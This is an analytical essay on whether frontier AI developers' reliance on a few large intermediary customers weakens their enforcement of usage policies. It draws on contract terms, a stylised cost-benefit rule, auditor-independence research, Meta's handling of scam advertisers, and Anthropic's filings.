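# Frontier AI developers' dependence on a few large customers, and what it does to enforcement of their usage rules

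## How frontier models reach users through other companies, and who enforces the rules

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Some people use these models in the developer's own app, but many others use them inside another company's product and may never learn whose model it is. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a company that runs a consumer chatbot on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, must tell people that they are talking to an AI but doesn't have to name Claude.

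An intermediary is a company that buys or resells access to a model and provides it to its own users. The end user is the person or organisation whose request finally reaches the model. A developer publishes a usage policy, its rules on what people may do with its models, and then has to enforce it on end users it has never dealt with, through intermediaries that are also its paying customers, some of them very large. A company's customer concentration is the share of its revenue that comes from its few largest customers. Where that share is high, punishing one of them can cost the developer a lot of revenue. People disagree about whether this makes developers lenient, and much of the disagreement is about who signs a contract with whom, who sends the bill, and who can tell one end user from another.

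### The routes from model to user

Developers reach users most directly through their own apps. Someone who signs up at Claude.ai makes a contract with Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the usage policy part of that contract. Anthropic also provides for identity checks, some with a live selfie, on consumer accounts but not on commercial plans, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*.

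Businesses can use the API, the interface through which their software sends requests to a model, and pay according to how much they use it. A bank might use the API to sort its own mail, for example. The bank is then both the customer and the end user, and the developer has a contract with it.

Other API customers build the model into something they sell. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow this, and so does OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. Coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot work this way, running on one or more developers' models, and so does much ordinary business software. In January 2026 the software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal to put OpenAI's models into its platforms. The value of the deal depends on how many of ServiceNow's customers use those models, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy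 enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). OpenAI therefore earns more from the deal as more people use its models through ServiceNow. People who reach a model through another company's product need not have a contract with the developer. xAI, which makes the Grok models, states in its terms that building its API into a product creates no direct contractual relationship between xAI and the product's end users.

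Customers can buy a developer's models through a cloud company's marketplace. Claude is sold through all three big cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* noted. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the customer pays the cloud company and must follow both its policies and Anthropic's. On two of these marketplaces, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the cloud company also hosts and manages the service.

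A US government agency can order Claude from Carahsoft, an authorised reseller that sells technology to the public sector, but the terms of use are between the agency and Anthropic. Carahsoft handles the order and plays no part in deciding what the agency may do with the model.

Companies can also combine these routes. One company may build its product on a second company's product, and the second company may buy access to the model through a cloud marketplace. Each additional company adds another contract between the model developer and the end user.

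### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an insurance company asks a coding tool to find the bug in a payment script, and the tool's maker buys access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The insurer and the tool maker are imaginary, but the terms between the tool maker and Anthropic are the published ones.

The engineer types her request into the tool. Her employer pays the tool maker under a contract, perhaps a monthly fee for each engineer. She has probably signed nothing, but the tool maker knows her name, or at least her work email address.

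The tool maker's servers add some of the surrounding code and send the full request to Bedrock under the tool maker's own Amazon account. The tool maker has one contract with Amazon for the cloud service and another with Anthropic for the use of Claude. Amazon bills the tool maker for the combined traffic of all its users. Amazon can tell which account sent the request, but not which engineer made it, unless the tool maker includes something that identifies her.

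Claude then produces the answer on a service that Amazon runs. Anthropic has a contract with the tool maker but not with the insurer or the engineer. It sends no invoice because the money comes through Amazon. It does not know the engineer's name and ordinarily cannot read her request. Anthropic states that its technology gives it no access to customers' inputs or outputs on Bedrock or Vertex. In older terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) described receiving usage data, such as the volume of a customer's use, but not the content.

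An exception applies to models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models." Anthropic may keep and review their inputs and outputs for safety, even on a cloud marketplace. This overrides any zero data retention agreement, under which a developer promises not to store requests and answers after processing them.

If the tool maker had bought directly from Anthropic's API, Amazon would not be involved. Anthropic would bill the tool maker and receive the engineer's request itself, but would still know her only as part of the traffic on the tool maker's account. On either route, Anthropic wrote the rules but is the company furthest from the engineer who might break them. The tool maker knows her name, but it earns money by keeping her as a user.

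### How the rules travel

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in an online tracker of companies' terms. The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including people who use its apps, companies that use its API, customers who get access through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of products built on Claude. It therefore covers the engineer at the insurer, whether or not she has heard of it.

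Anthropic prohibits many obviously harmful uses of Claude, such as developing weapons or writing malware. When Claude recommends a medical treatment or the rejection of a job applicant, a qualified person must generally review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Other rules protect Anthropic's business by forbidding anyone to train another AI model on Claude's outputs without permission or to resell access through unauthorised channels. The rules also vary by customer. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor the restrictions in its contracts with certain government bodies to their public mission and legal powers, and customers in security and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through its programmes.

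A rule on a website hardly binds someone who has never agreed to it, so developers have to pass their rules on through contracts. They usually do this with a flow-down clause, which requires an intermediary to hold its own users to the developer's rules. Anthropic now allows a customer "and its Users" to use Claude only if they comply with Anthropic's terms, which include the usage policy and the list of countries it serves. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account. If a third party sues Anthropic because one of the customer's users broke the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment.

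The earlier wording was softer: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) required the customer to use "reasonable efforts" to make its users comply. An intermediary that had tried and failed could argue that it had met this requirement, which is harder to argue under the present wording. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 terms already let Anthropic suspend a customer when any of its users broke the rules and already required the customer to cover the resulting lawsuits.

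OpenAI's terms are similar. Its customers promise not to let end users violate its policies, and they are responsible for everything end users do under the customers' accounts, including people who come in through a customer's own application. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* require a company building on its models to follow its Prohibited Use Policy and to offer its product only in regions where Google makes the service available. ConductAtlas, a tracking service, interprets that policy as also covering the builder's own users, so that one user's violation could have consequences for the builder, but this is not Google's wording.

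Intermediaries pass the rules on in different ways. The contract database behind Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* holds three software agreements that share a sentence in which the buyer agrees to be bound by the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms. Databricks, a data-software company, reprints OpenAI's *Usage Policies* in its documentation, including the warning that people who break the rules may lose access.

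A flow-down clause gives the developer somebody to hold responsible, but the developer still has to find out what happened. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with its policy, including requests to verify who the customer is and how it uses the service. If Anthropic suspected that someone at the insurer was writing malware, it could question the tool maker. The terms set no deadline for an answer and do not define a reasonable request. The duty also applies only to the customer, here the tool maker, so Anthropic has no matching right to question the insurer. Google's published procedure is less formal. *Abuse monitoring*, Google's guide for users of its Gemini API, describes emailing a user to understand how they use the model and to look for ways to bring that use within the rules.

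All of these are standard terms. Anthropic allows amendments signed by both sides, and very large customers have the most to gain from asking for them. ServiceNow and OpenAI did not disclose their contract terms. Published terms may therefore not show what the largest intermediaries have promised to do about their own users, or how quickly a developer is allowed to act against those intermediaries.

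### From a blocked answer to a closed account

The mildest response to a suspect request is to block the output, which software does in real time. Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A warning is more serious. Beyond that, Anthropic can throttle an account (restrict how much it can use the model), suspend it, or terminate it. Google takes similar steps for the Gemini API, from an email to temporary limits, temporary suspension, and finally permanent closure. Permanent closure, which Google calls a last resort, can extend to other Google services. Customers can appeal suspension and closure. An access cutoff is a developer's decision to end or sharply reduce a customer's use of its models, through any of these steps.

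Anthropic must normally give a commercial customer 30 days' notice of termination, its harshest sanction on paper, and a customer accused of a breach can use that time to fix it. Anthropic can terminate immediately only because of a legal prohibition. Suspension has no such waiting period and requires only a reasonable belief that the customer "or any User" is breaking the rules, so it is better suited to urgent cases. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* give schools less protection, allowing the company to end their access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it believes there is misuse.

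OpenAI has broadened its right to suspend customers. Under its earlier *Business Terms*, since replaced, it could suspend a customer for "repeated or material violations" of its policies and had to make reasonable efforts to let the customer fix the problem first. Under the May 2025 agreement, it can suspend a customer for any violation and need only make reasonable efforts to give notice. A version dated 1 January 2026 keeps similar grounds for suspension, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

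When Anthropic suspends or terminates an intermediary's account, all of the intermediary's users lose access. If a coding tool has a million users and fifty of them are writing ransomware, suspending the tool maker cuts off Claude for those fifty and for the 999,950 who did nothing wrong. The innocent users have no contract with Anthropic that would let them complain, and Anthropic accepts no liability to the tool maker for losses from a suspension. The harm is smaller if the tool can switch everyone to another developer's model, but then the fifty can switch too. Anthropic may also suspend only part of its services, which keeps some of the tool's functions working but still doesn't single out the people who broke the rules.

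OpenAI may also take the narrower step of asking a customer to suspend one end user's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer does not act promptly. This works well for a company's ChatGPT workspace, where each employee has an account under the employer's, but badly for a coding tool. OpenAI's older terms distinguish people with such accounts from people who reach the model through a customer's own application, and the latter may have no account that OpenAI could close. In that case, only the tool maker can remove the individual, and if it refuses, OpenAI can only impose sanctions that hurt everyone else who uses the tool.

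People disagree about what decides whether a developer uses these powers against a large intermediary. Some think dependence weakens enforcement. They can cite Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that Anthropic conceded in the filing that tighter restrictions on rule-breaking customers could slow its revenue growth. Others reply that developers have both the bargaining power and the motive to enforce, because intermediaries need the best models and a serious case of misuse could hurt a developer more than losing a customer would. A third group thinks enforcement depends on what developers can see rather than on their willingness to act, because they can't act on requests they never read. And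 some suspect that access decisions serve developers' competitive interests more than safety, because developers sell their own coding tools and forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.

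## The case that dependence on large customers weakens enforcement

In the earlier example, fifty of a coding tool's million users are writing ransomware with a developer's model. If the tool's maker pays the developer $50,000 a year, the developer loses almost no revenue by ending its access. If the maker pays $500 million, the developer would lose a noticeable share of its annual revenue, so it has reason to ask for more evidence, allow more time and settle for a promise to stop the misuse. This can happen without anyone at the developer being dishonest, as long as the people deciding are aware of how much revenue they could lose.

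Hardly anyone has made this argument about AI developers in print, although several writers have come close. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has written that much of the profit in generative AI lies in other companies' use of developers' APIs, and that existing safety tools are less sophisticated than those of the big web platforms. These claims don't amount to saying that large customers escape enforcement. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, has called the reliance of OpenAI and Anthropic on their top customers "a level of concentration risk unseen in any other software category we track", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. But concentration risk ordinarily means a risk to revenue, not to enforcement.

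Other writers on access to AI models worry that developers cut customers off too readily. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* notes that each major model provider has a policy that lets it disconnect app makers that compete with it, and *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes a "kill switch" that a dominant provider can use against customers who become rivals. So the argument that developers are too lenient has to rest on their incentives and on how other industries have behaved under similar ones.

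### Why a large account is harder to punish

The more a customer pays, the more revenue a developer loses by cutting it off, and a developer with high fixed costs has few ways to absorb that loss. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the coming years. Anthropic must pay much of that even if customers leave or use less.

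Most of the harm from a breach falls on people outside the deal. When ransomware locks a hospital's files, the hospital and its patients bear the damage. Because they aren't the developer's customers, they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. The developer loses money only if a court or regulator makes it pay or bad publicity drives away other customers, and its contracts pass part of even that loss on to the intermediary.

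Large customers can also retaliate. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by use, Kahn reported, and many contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. A tool maker that resents an investigation can quietly send more of its traffic to another developer's model if its product already runs on several. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote in August 2025 that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, then Anthropic's two largest customers, could switch providers fairly easily. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, as ProMarket noted, so the tool's owner now has its own AI business.

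Customers don't switch as freely as this suggests. In the same article, VentureBeat cited a figure that 66% of enterprises upgrade to a newer model from their existing provider instead of switching. Anthropic has also been offering discounts to enterprise customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments, which weaken the threat to leave. However, these deals covered a small part of the commitments, as Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June 2026.

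Sales staff may also have a say in the decision. Developers publish little about how they divide these cases between safety and sales staff, so this part of the argument rests on how companies usually work. Each large account has a manager who knows the customer's staff and has a sales target to meet. When the evidence is unclear, that manager can offer an innocent explanation, which will often be right. A potential victim, such as the hospital, has no one to present its side to the developer.

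The evidence is often unclear. A program that encrypts every file on a disk may be ransomware or a backup tool, and security firms write malicious code to test their clients' defences. Anthropic needs a "reasonable belief" before it suspends a customer, which leaves a good deal to judgement. A developer might close a small customer's account on weak evidence but ask a large customer for an explanation on the same evidence, and it could defend both decisions under its terms.

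### A rule for when to end access

These pressures fit into a simple rule. A developer that cared only about money would end a customer's access when

p × L > m × R × (1 − r)

On the left, p is the chance that the breach costs the developer something, and L is the amount it would cost. Their product is the expected cost of doing nothing. On the right, R is what the customer pays the developer in a year, and m is the fraction of that revenue left after the cost of serving the customer. The last term, r, is the share of the lost business that returns by other routes, for instance when engineers who lose Claude in one coding tool sign up for it in another. The right side is the profit the developer would lose by cutting the customer off.

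In an example with invented numbers, one customer pays a developer $500 million a year and another pays $50,000. For both, the margin is 0.5, 40% of the lost business comes back (r = 0.4), and a breach that goes wrong costs the developer $1 billion. Cutting off the large customer costs 0.5 × $500 million × 0.6, or $150 million, so it is worthwhile only if p, the chance of that $1 billion loss, is above 15%. Cutting off the small customer costs $15,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.0015%, or about 1 in 67,000. The developer would therefore drop the small customer on a faint suspicion but keep the large one despite a 10% chance of losing $1 billion.

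The thresholds move when the assumptions do:

| Invented assumptions | p needed to cut off the $500 million customer | p needed to cut off the $50,000 customer |
|---|---|---|
| As above (m = 0.5, r = 0.4, L = $1 billion) | 15% | 0.0015% |
| No lost business returns (r = 0) | 25% | 0.0025% |
| Higher margin (m = 0.9) | 27% | 0.0027% |
| Cheaper breach (L = $100 million) | Never | 0.015% |
| Costlier breach (L = $10 billion) | 1.5% | 0.00015% |

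If a breach would cost the developer $100 million, it never cuts off the large customer, even when the loss is certain, because a cutoff would cost $150 million. For a costlier breach, the decision depends on how much of the damage the developer has to pay for. Suppose the ransomware does $10 billion of damage and the developer pays a tenth of it. The developer then cuts off the large customer once the probability of that loss reaches 15%. That threshold would fall to 1.5% if it had to pay for all the damage.

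The margin, m, is hard to estimate because it depends on what happens to the computing capacity a customer was using after that customer leaves. Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, Kahn reported, which would put m at a half or above. But if the developer has already committed to pay for the computers and they then stand idle, it loses almost all of the customer's payment, and m is close to one. If other customers are waiting for that capacity, the developer can sell it to them and loses very little.

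In every row of the table, the large customer's threshold is 10,000 times the small one's, or would be if a probability could exceed 100%. This gap comes entirely from holding L fixed while R changes. If the cost of a breach grew in proportion to R, so that L was always twice R, the threshold would be 15% for both customers. The argument therefore holds only if L grows more slowly than R. That is plausible for a single ransomware attack, which does the same damage whichever account it came from. It is less plausible for a large intermediary that has more users who might break the rules, or whose name would draw heavy press coverage.

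Returning business, measured by r, reduces the revenue lost to a cutoff, but the people who return may include the fifty who were writing ransomware. If the risk returns in the same proportion as the revenue, the cutoff removes only 60% of the expected loss. The factor (1 − r) then appears on both sides and cancels out, so the threshold for the large customer rises from 15% to 25%.

### What the rule leaves out

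The rule covers only keeping or dropping the customer and leaves out milder sanctions such as throttling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that temporary throttling costs 2% of the large customer's yearly revenue and halves the risk. The developer loses about $3 million in profit but saves half of p × L, so throttling is worthwhile once p is above 0.6%, even for a developer that would never consider a cutoff.

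If throttling also carries a 10% chance that the tool maker takes all its business elsewhere, the expected cost rises by $15 million and the threshold rises to about 3.6%, which is still far below 15%. Dependence may therefore push developers towards measures the customer will tolerate more than it prevents enforcement.

Precedent could favor either leniency or a cutoff. When other customers learn that a large account escaped punishment, they have less reason to police their own users, so the harm from leniency spreads well beyond the one case. But an intermediary that sees a competitor lose access overnight may move part of its traffic to a second developer as insurance, and then the developer that made the cutoff loses more than R.

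Large intermediaries also have more innocent users, and even a developer with no interest in the money would hesitate to cut them all off. An outsider who sees a large customer get a second chance therefore can't tell whether the developer was protecting its revenue or those users.

Liability affects the rule only through L. A law that made developers pay for the harm their models help to cause would raise L, while a contract that makes the intermediary pay instead lowers it. Some developers also have non-financial duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. A board that took this duty seriously would count some of the hospital's loss as its own, though it would still have to decide how much.

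### How auditors treat their most important clients

Auditors have faced a similar conflict for much longer. A company hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts, so a strict auditor risks losing the client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than $50 million, and Fox School's *A balancing act* suggests that the partner in charge may have given in to Enron because it was such a large and visible client. One scandal can't show how auditors usually behave, but researchers have studied thousands of other audits.

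Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, started from the premise that an auditor loses more in fees when a large client leaves, but also faces bigger lawsuits and more damage to its name if it botches that client's audit. In the terms of the rule, L rises along with R. They traced the 1996 audits of 6,747 US companies by the biggest accounting firms to 499 local offices. The offices matter because no firm's largest client made up even 0.2% of the total sales of its clients nationwide, whereas the average client made up about 8% of the total for an office. They measured a client's importance by its sales relative to those of the office's other public clients, as a stand-in for its share of the fees.

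Their first test used the 2,439 companies that were making losses or running short of cash. For such a company, the auditor must decide whether to issue a going-concern report, a public warning of substantial doubt that the company will last another year. Clients often change auditors after receiving one. The auditors issued 224 going-concern reports, and more important clients were more likely to get one (p = 0.06, just short of the usual 5% standard). The second test covered 4,952 companies and looked at accruals, the gap between reported profit and cash, which managers can use to improve their reported results. More important clients had smaller accruals, and the statistical evidence for this was much stronger. In both tests, auditors appeared tougher on more important clients. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC while it was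 considering whether to ban auditors from selling consulting to their audit clients.

Later studies found conflicting results. *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions* (Lim, 2016) repeated the tests with newer data and actual fees. It found that auditors allowed higher-paying clients more freedom over accruals but treated them no differently in going-concern reports. *Client Importance and Audit Quality* (Hossain, Coulton and Wang, 2023) measured each client's share of an individual partner's fees and found that important clients were treated more strictly on both accruals and going-concern reports. *Client importance and audit quality* (Chen, Li and Chi, 2018) used data from China on audit adjustments, which the public does not see, and found worse audits for the more important clients.

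The two results that show leniency concern judgements that outsiders would struggle to check. Lim found leniency in accruals but not in public warnings, and Chen and colleagues found it in undisclosed adjustments. Hossain and colleagues' result on accruals doesn't fit, so this is only a suspected pattern. If it also holds for AI developers, a large intermediary couldn't count on leniency in a notorious case, but it would benefit from the developer leaving some questions unasked.

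Liability seems to matter a great deal. *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* (2010) reports that from 1995 to 2000 individual auditors were less likely to qualify or otherwise modify their opinion on an important client's accounts, while from 2001 to 2004 they were more likely to. Between the two periods, China changed its laws and regulation in investors' favour. Other things changed in those years too, but the shift is in the direction the rule predicts when L rises.

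When an auditor resigns from a client, it is the closest equivalent in auditing to an AI developer cutting off a customer's access. *Client influence and auditor independence revisited* (Adams, Krishnan and Krishnan, 2021) found that auditors with risky clients were, on average, more likely to resign from the influential ones. This counts against the view that dependence protects large customers, at least when a customer is plainly dangerous to keep.

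A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers stronger evidence for the broader point that it matters who pays the person applying the rules. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat a sample of the readings. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the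 new one, so the difference didn't come from picking more honest people. Because the changes came as a package, the experiment could not show how much each part contributed. It also didn't test whether auditors favoured large clients over small ones.

Developers seem to have weaker reasons than auditors to be strict with their customers. Auditors sell their judgement, so a reputation for weakness damages what their clients pay for. A coding-tool company buys a model for how well it writes code, and may not care how strict the developer is with others. An auditor must also examine every client and sign a public opinion, while a developer can leave a suspicion unexamined and publish nothing. In its dependence on large customers, a developer resembles a local audit office more than a national firm. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months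 of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Australian auditing guidance, which Reynolds and Francis cite, suggests that an office should not regularly draw more than 15% of its fees from one client.

### Meta and the advertisers it suspected

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to enforce its rules against the advertisers who pay it, and in China it sells to many of them through intermediaries. Reuters published two investigations based on Meta's internal documents in November and December 2025 (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure.

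Several of the documents closely match the mechanisms. Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected scammers higher prices, which Stone said was meant to make them less competitive in its ad auctions. Meta did not block a small advertiser until it had at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" accumulated more than 500 without being shut down.

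Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, Meta did not let the team that vetted suspicious advertisers take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote of "specific revenue guardrails" and said the limit also had to cover revenue lost from honest advertisements blocked by mistake. Stone replied that the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025.

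Another document compared the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from scam advertisements carrying "higher legal risk" with the fines it expected, of up to $1 billion. Under the decision rule, with the invented values of m and r from above, a year of that revenue is worth $2.1 billion in profit, so even a fine of $1 billion that was certain to be imposed would not make Meta give it up. The same document recorded that Meta's leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

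Meta's Chinese advertising business looks most like the trade in AI models. Meta sold most of this advertising through 11 large agencies, which resold access to smaller agencies, which dealt with the advertisers, and Meta often didn't know who the advertisers were. When its software flagged an advertisement from one of the 11, the advertisement kept running until a human reviewed it, which could take days. One official partner, Yinolink, used Meta's leniency as a selling point, promising clients on its website an "80% lower chance of suspension".

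In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month, more than three-quarters of it through accounts with these protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing a small group of accounts worth $2.8 million a month, and first checked that the staff responsible for advertising growth would not object. According to the document, advertisers would reroute their business through other accounts and the revenue would probably return. That means a high r, and the violations would have returned with the revenue. Stone told Reuters that the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

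Meta could enforce more strictly when it chose to. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. After Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, weighed in, Meta paused the team's work and then disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

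Meta is still an imperfect comparison for AI developers. It can inspect the advertisements on its own platforms, whereas a developer may be unable to read what end users send. The fraud came mostly from small and medium-sized businesses that the agencies had recruited, not from Meta's two largest advertisers, Shein and Temu. The documents are therefore better evidence that Meta protected powerful resellers than that it protected large customers in general. Meta also earned its $16 billion from the forbidden advertisements, so enforcing the rules meant giving up that income. But a coding tool with fifty ransomware writers among a million users earns almost all of its money from the others, so the developer loses almost nothing if the tool maker can find and remove the fifty.

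## The case that developers have the bargaining power and the motive to enforce

Threatening to leave protects a customer from enforcement only if it has a good alternative supplier and losing its revenue would hurt the developer. On the opposing view, most intermediaries meet neither condition, so developers can enforce their rules even against big customers. They also have good reason to, because ignoring ransomware activity on a large account could cost them far more than the account is worth.

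### What a coding tool loses without the best model

Cursor and GitHub Copilot let engineers pick a model from a menu, so an engineer who uses Claude every day will notice if it disappears. If a rival tool still offers Claude, she can ask her employer to switch. The tool maker could lose many users this way, while Anthropic would lose one account and might keep some of those users through the rival tool.

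A tool maker in that position has reason to answer a developer's questions quickly, and to remove its fifty ransomware writers before the developer suspends everyone. The threat can work even if the developer never carries it out, so a low number of cutoffs would not by itself show that the developer is lenient.

The strength of the threat depends on how far ahead the developer's model is. InterCapital, an investment firm, cites enterprise surveys in which Claude handles between 42% and 54% of companies' coding work, against about 21% for OpenAI's models. Even at the top of that range, nearly half of the work runs on other models. The leading model also changes over time. Companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models are released, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third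 by volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Volume doesn't measure spending, and OpenAI had been cutting its prices, but a tool maker in a dispute with Anthropic that week would have had a serious alternative.

Some customers have already used such alternatives. Sacra, citing a November 2026 Forbes report, noted that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook moved because of competition, not enforcement, but a customer angry about an investigation could do the same.

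Makers of coding tools can also train their own models. Sacra reports that Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published for others to download, run and modify. No outside developer can switch off a copy that Cursor runs itself. If a tool maker moves its users to such a model, Anthropic's usage policy no longer applies to them, so the fifty could carry on, perhaps with a somewhat weaker model.

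SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, AP reported in *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). When the sale closed in August, Cursor (2026) announced that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (the chips that train and run AI models) and would use them to build stronger and cheaper models. It had released one of these, Grok 4.6, that week. Engineers who prefer Claude may not accept Grok in its place, but Cursor, unlike most other tool makers, no longer needs another company's permission to offer a model.

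### Replacing the lost revenue

When computing capacity is scarce, a developer can resell a banned customer's share or stop renting it. Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quoted the company's explanation that it had used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. That was about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, written before the listing, noted that Anthropic had introduced usage limits that frustrated many customers. With spare capacity, Anthropic would probably not have paid the higher short-term prices or limited use.

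When capacity is scarce, cutting off a customer costs the developer less. In the decision rule, the $500 million customer cost $250 million a year to serve, and the developer ended its access once the chance of a $1 billion loss passed 15%. If losing this customer instead lets the developer give up short-term capacity that costs 50% more (a hypothetical premium), the developer saves $375 million a year and the threshold falls to 7.5%.

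This advantage may be temporary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online. The long-term capacity would be harder to give up. Nolan also reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A seller with more demand than it can meet has little reason to lower its prices, although the price cuts may also reflect newer models costing less to run.

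After a cutoff, Anthropic can recover some of the lost business through Claude Code, its own coding tool. InterCapital puts that product's run-rate revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. When an engineer moves to Claude Code, Anthropic gains a direct contract with her or her employer and can act against her account alone if she breaks the rules. But this works only for people who care more about the model than about the tool. Another drawback is that products like this drove Spellbook away.

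Growth also makes a lost account easier to bear. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. A customer paying $500 million a year contributes $125 million a quarter, about two days' worth of that increase. Losing the customer would still cost Anthropic $125 million a quarter, because it could have had the growth and kept the account. Fast growth therefore matters most if managers worry about the company's survival or about missing its sales forecasts. A manager who only wants the highest profit would give the account the same weight as before.

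### What Anthropic owes and what its customers owe it

In June 2026 analysts at the data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's revenue their highest score among the frontier developers, partly because they thought contracts kept its business customers from leaving, whereas consumer companies rely on habit. Anthropic's S-1 four months later gave less reason to believe this, because it showed that those customers had committed to little compared with the company's own computing bills.

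The sums below, from Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Sacra and Nolan, show the size of the mismatch.

| Anthropic's position | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Spending commitments, running to 2045 and nearly all for computing | about 900 |
| Part of those commitments due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | 70.7 |
| Future revenue under contract on 30 September 2026 | 13.8 |
| Revenue from July to September 2026 | 17.0 |
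| Cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September 2026 | 146.6 |
| Net proceeds of the November 2026 share sales | about 117 |

Contracted revenue covers about a fifth of the year's commitments. The rest must come from customers who are free to leave, or from savings and borrowing. Anthropic told investors, in a passage Kahn quoted, that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. This is the best evidence for the intermediaries' side, because a company with such large obligations has a strong reason to avoid disputes with its customers.

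However, Anthropic's savings and the proceeds of the share sales together come to more than three and a half times the year's commitments, so it could lose a very large account and still pay its suppliers. Paying them will be harder in later years. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, according to Sacra, or roughly $105 billion a year, while revenue at the third quarter's pace is about $68 billion a year. To meet those bills, Anthropic needs total customer spending to keep growing, but it doesn't need any particular customer.

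That isn't certain. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A customer that already doubts AI is worth the money needs less provocation to leave.

Some of the commitments can be ended early. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted SpaceX's S-1, which says that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. If demand fell, Anthropic could shed $15 billion a year of spending within a few months. SpaceX could also use the clause to retaliate if Anthropic cut off Cursor, though it would lose that $15 billion a year.

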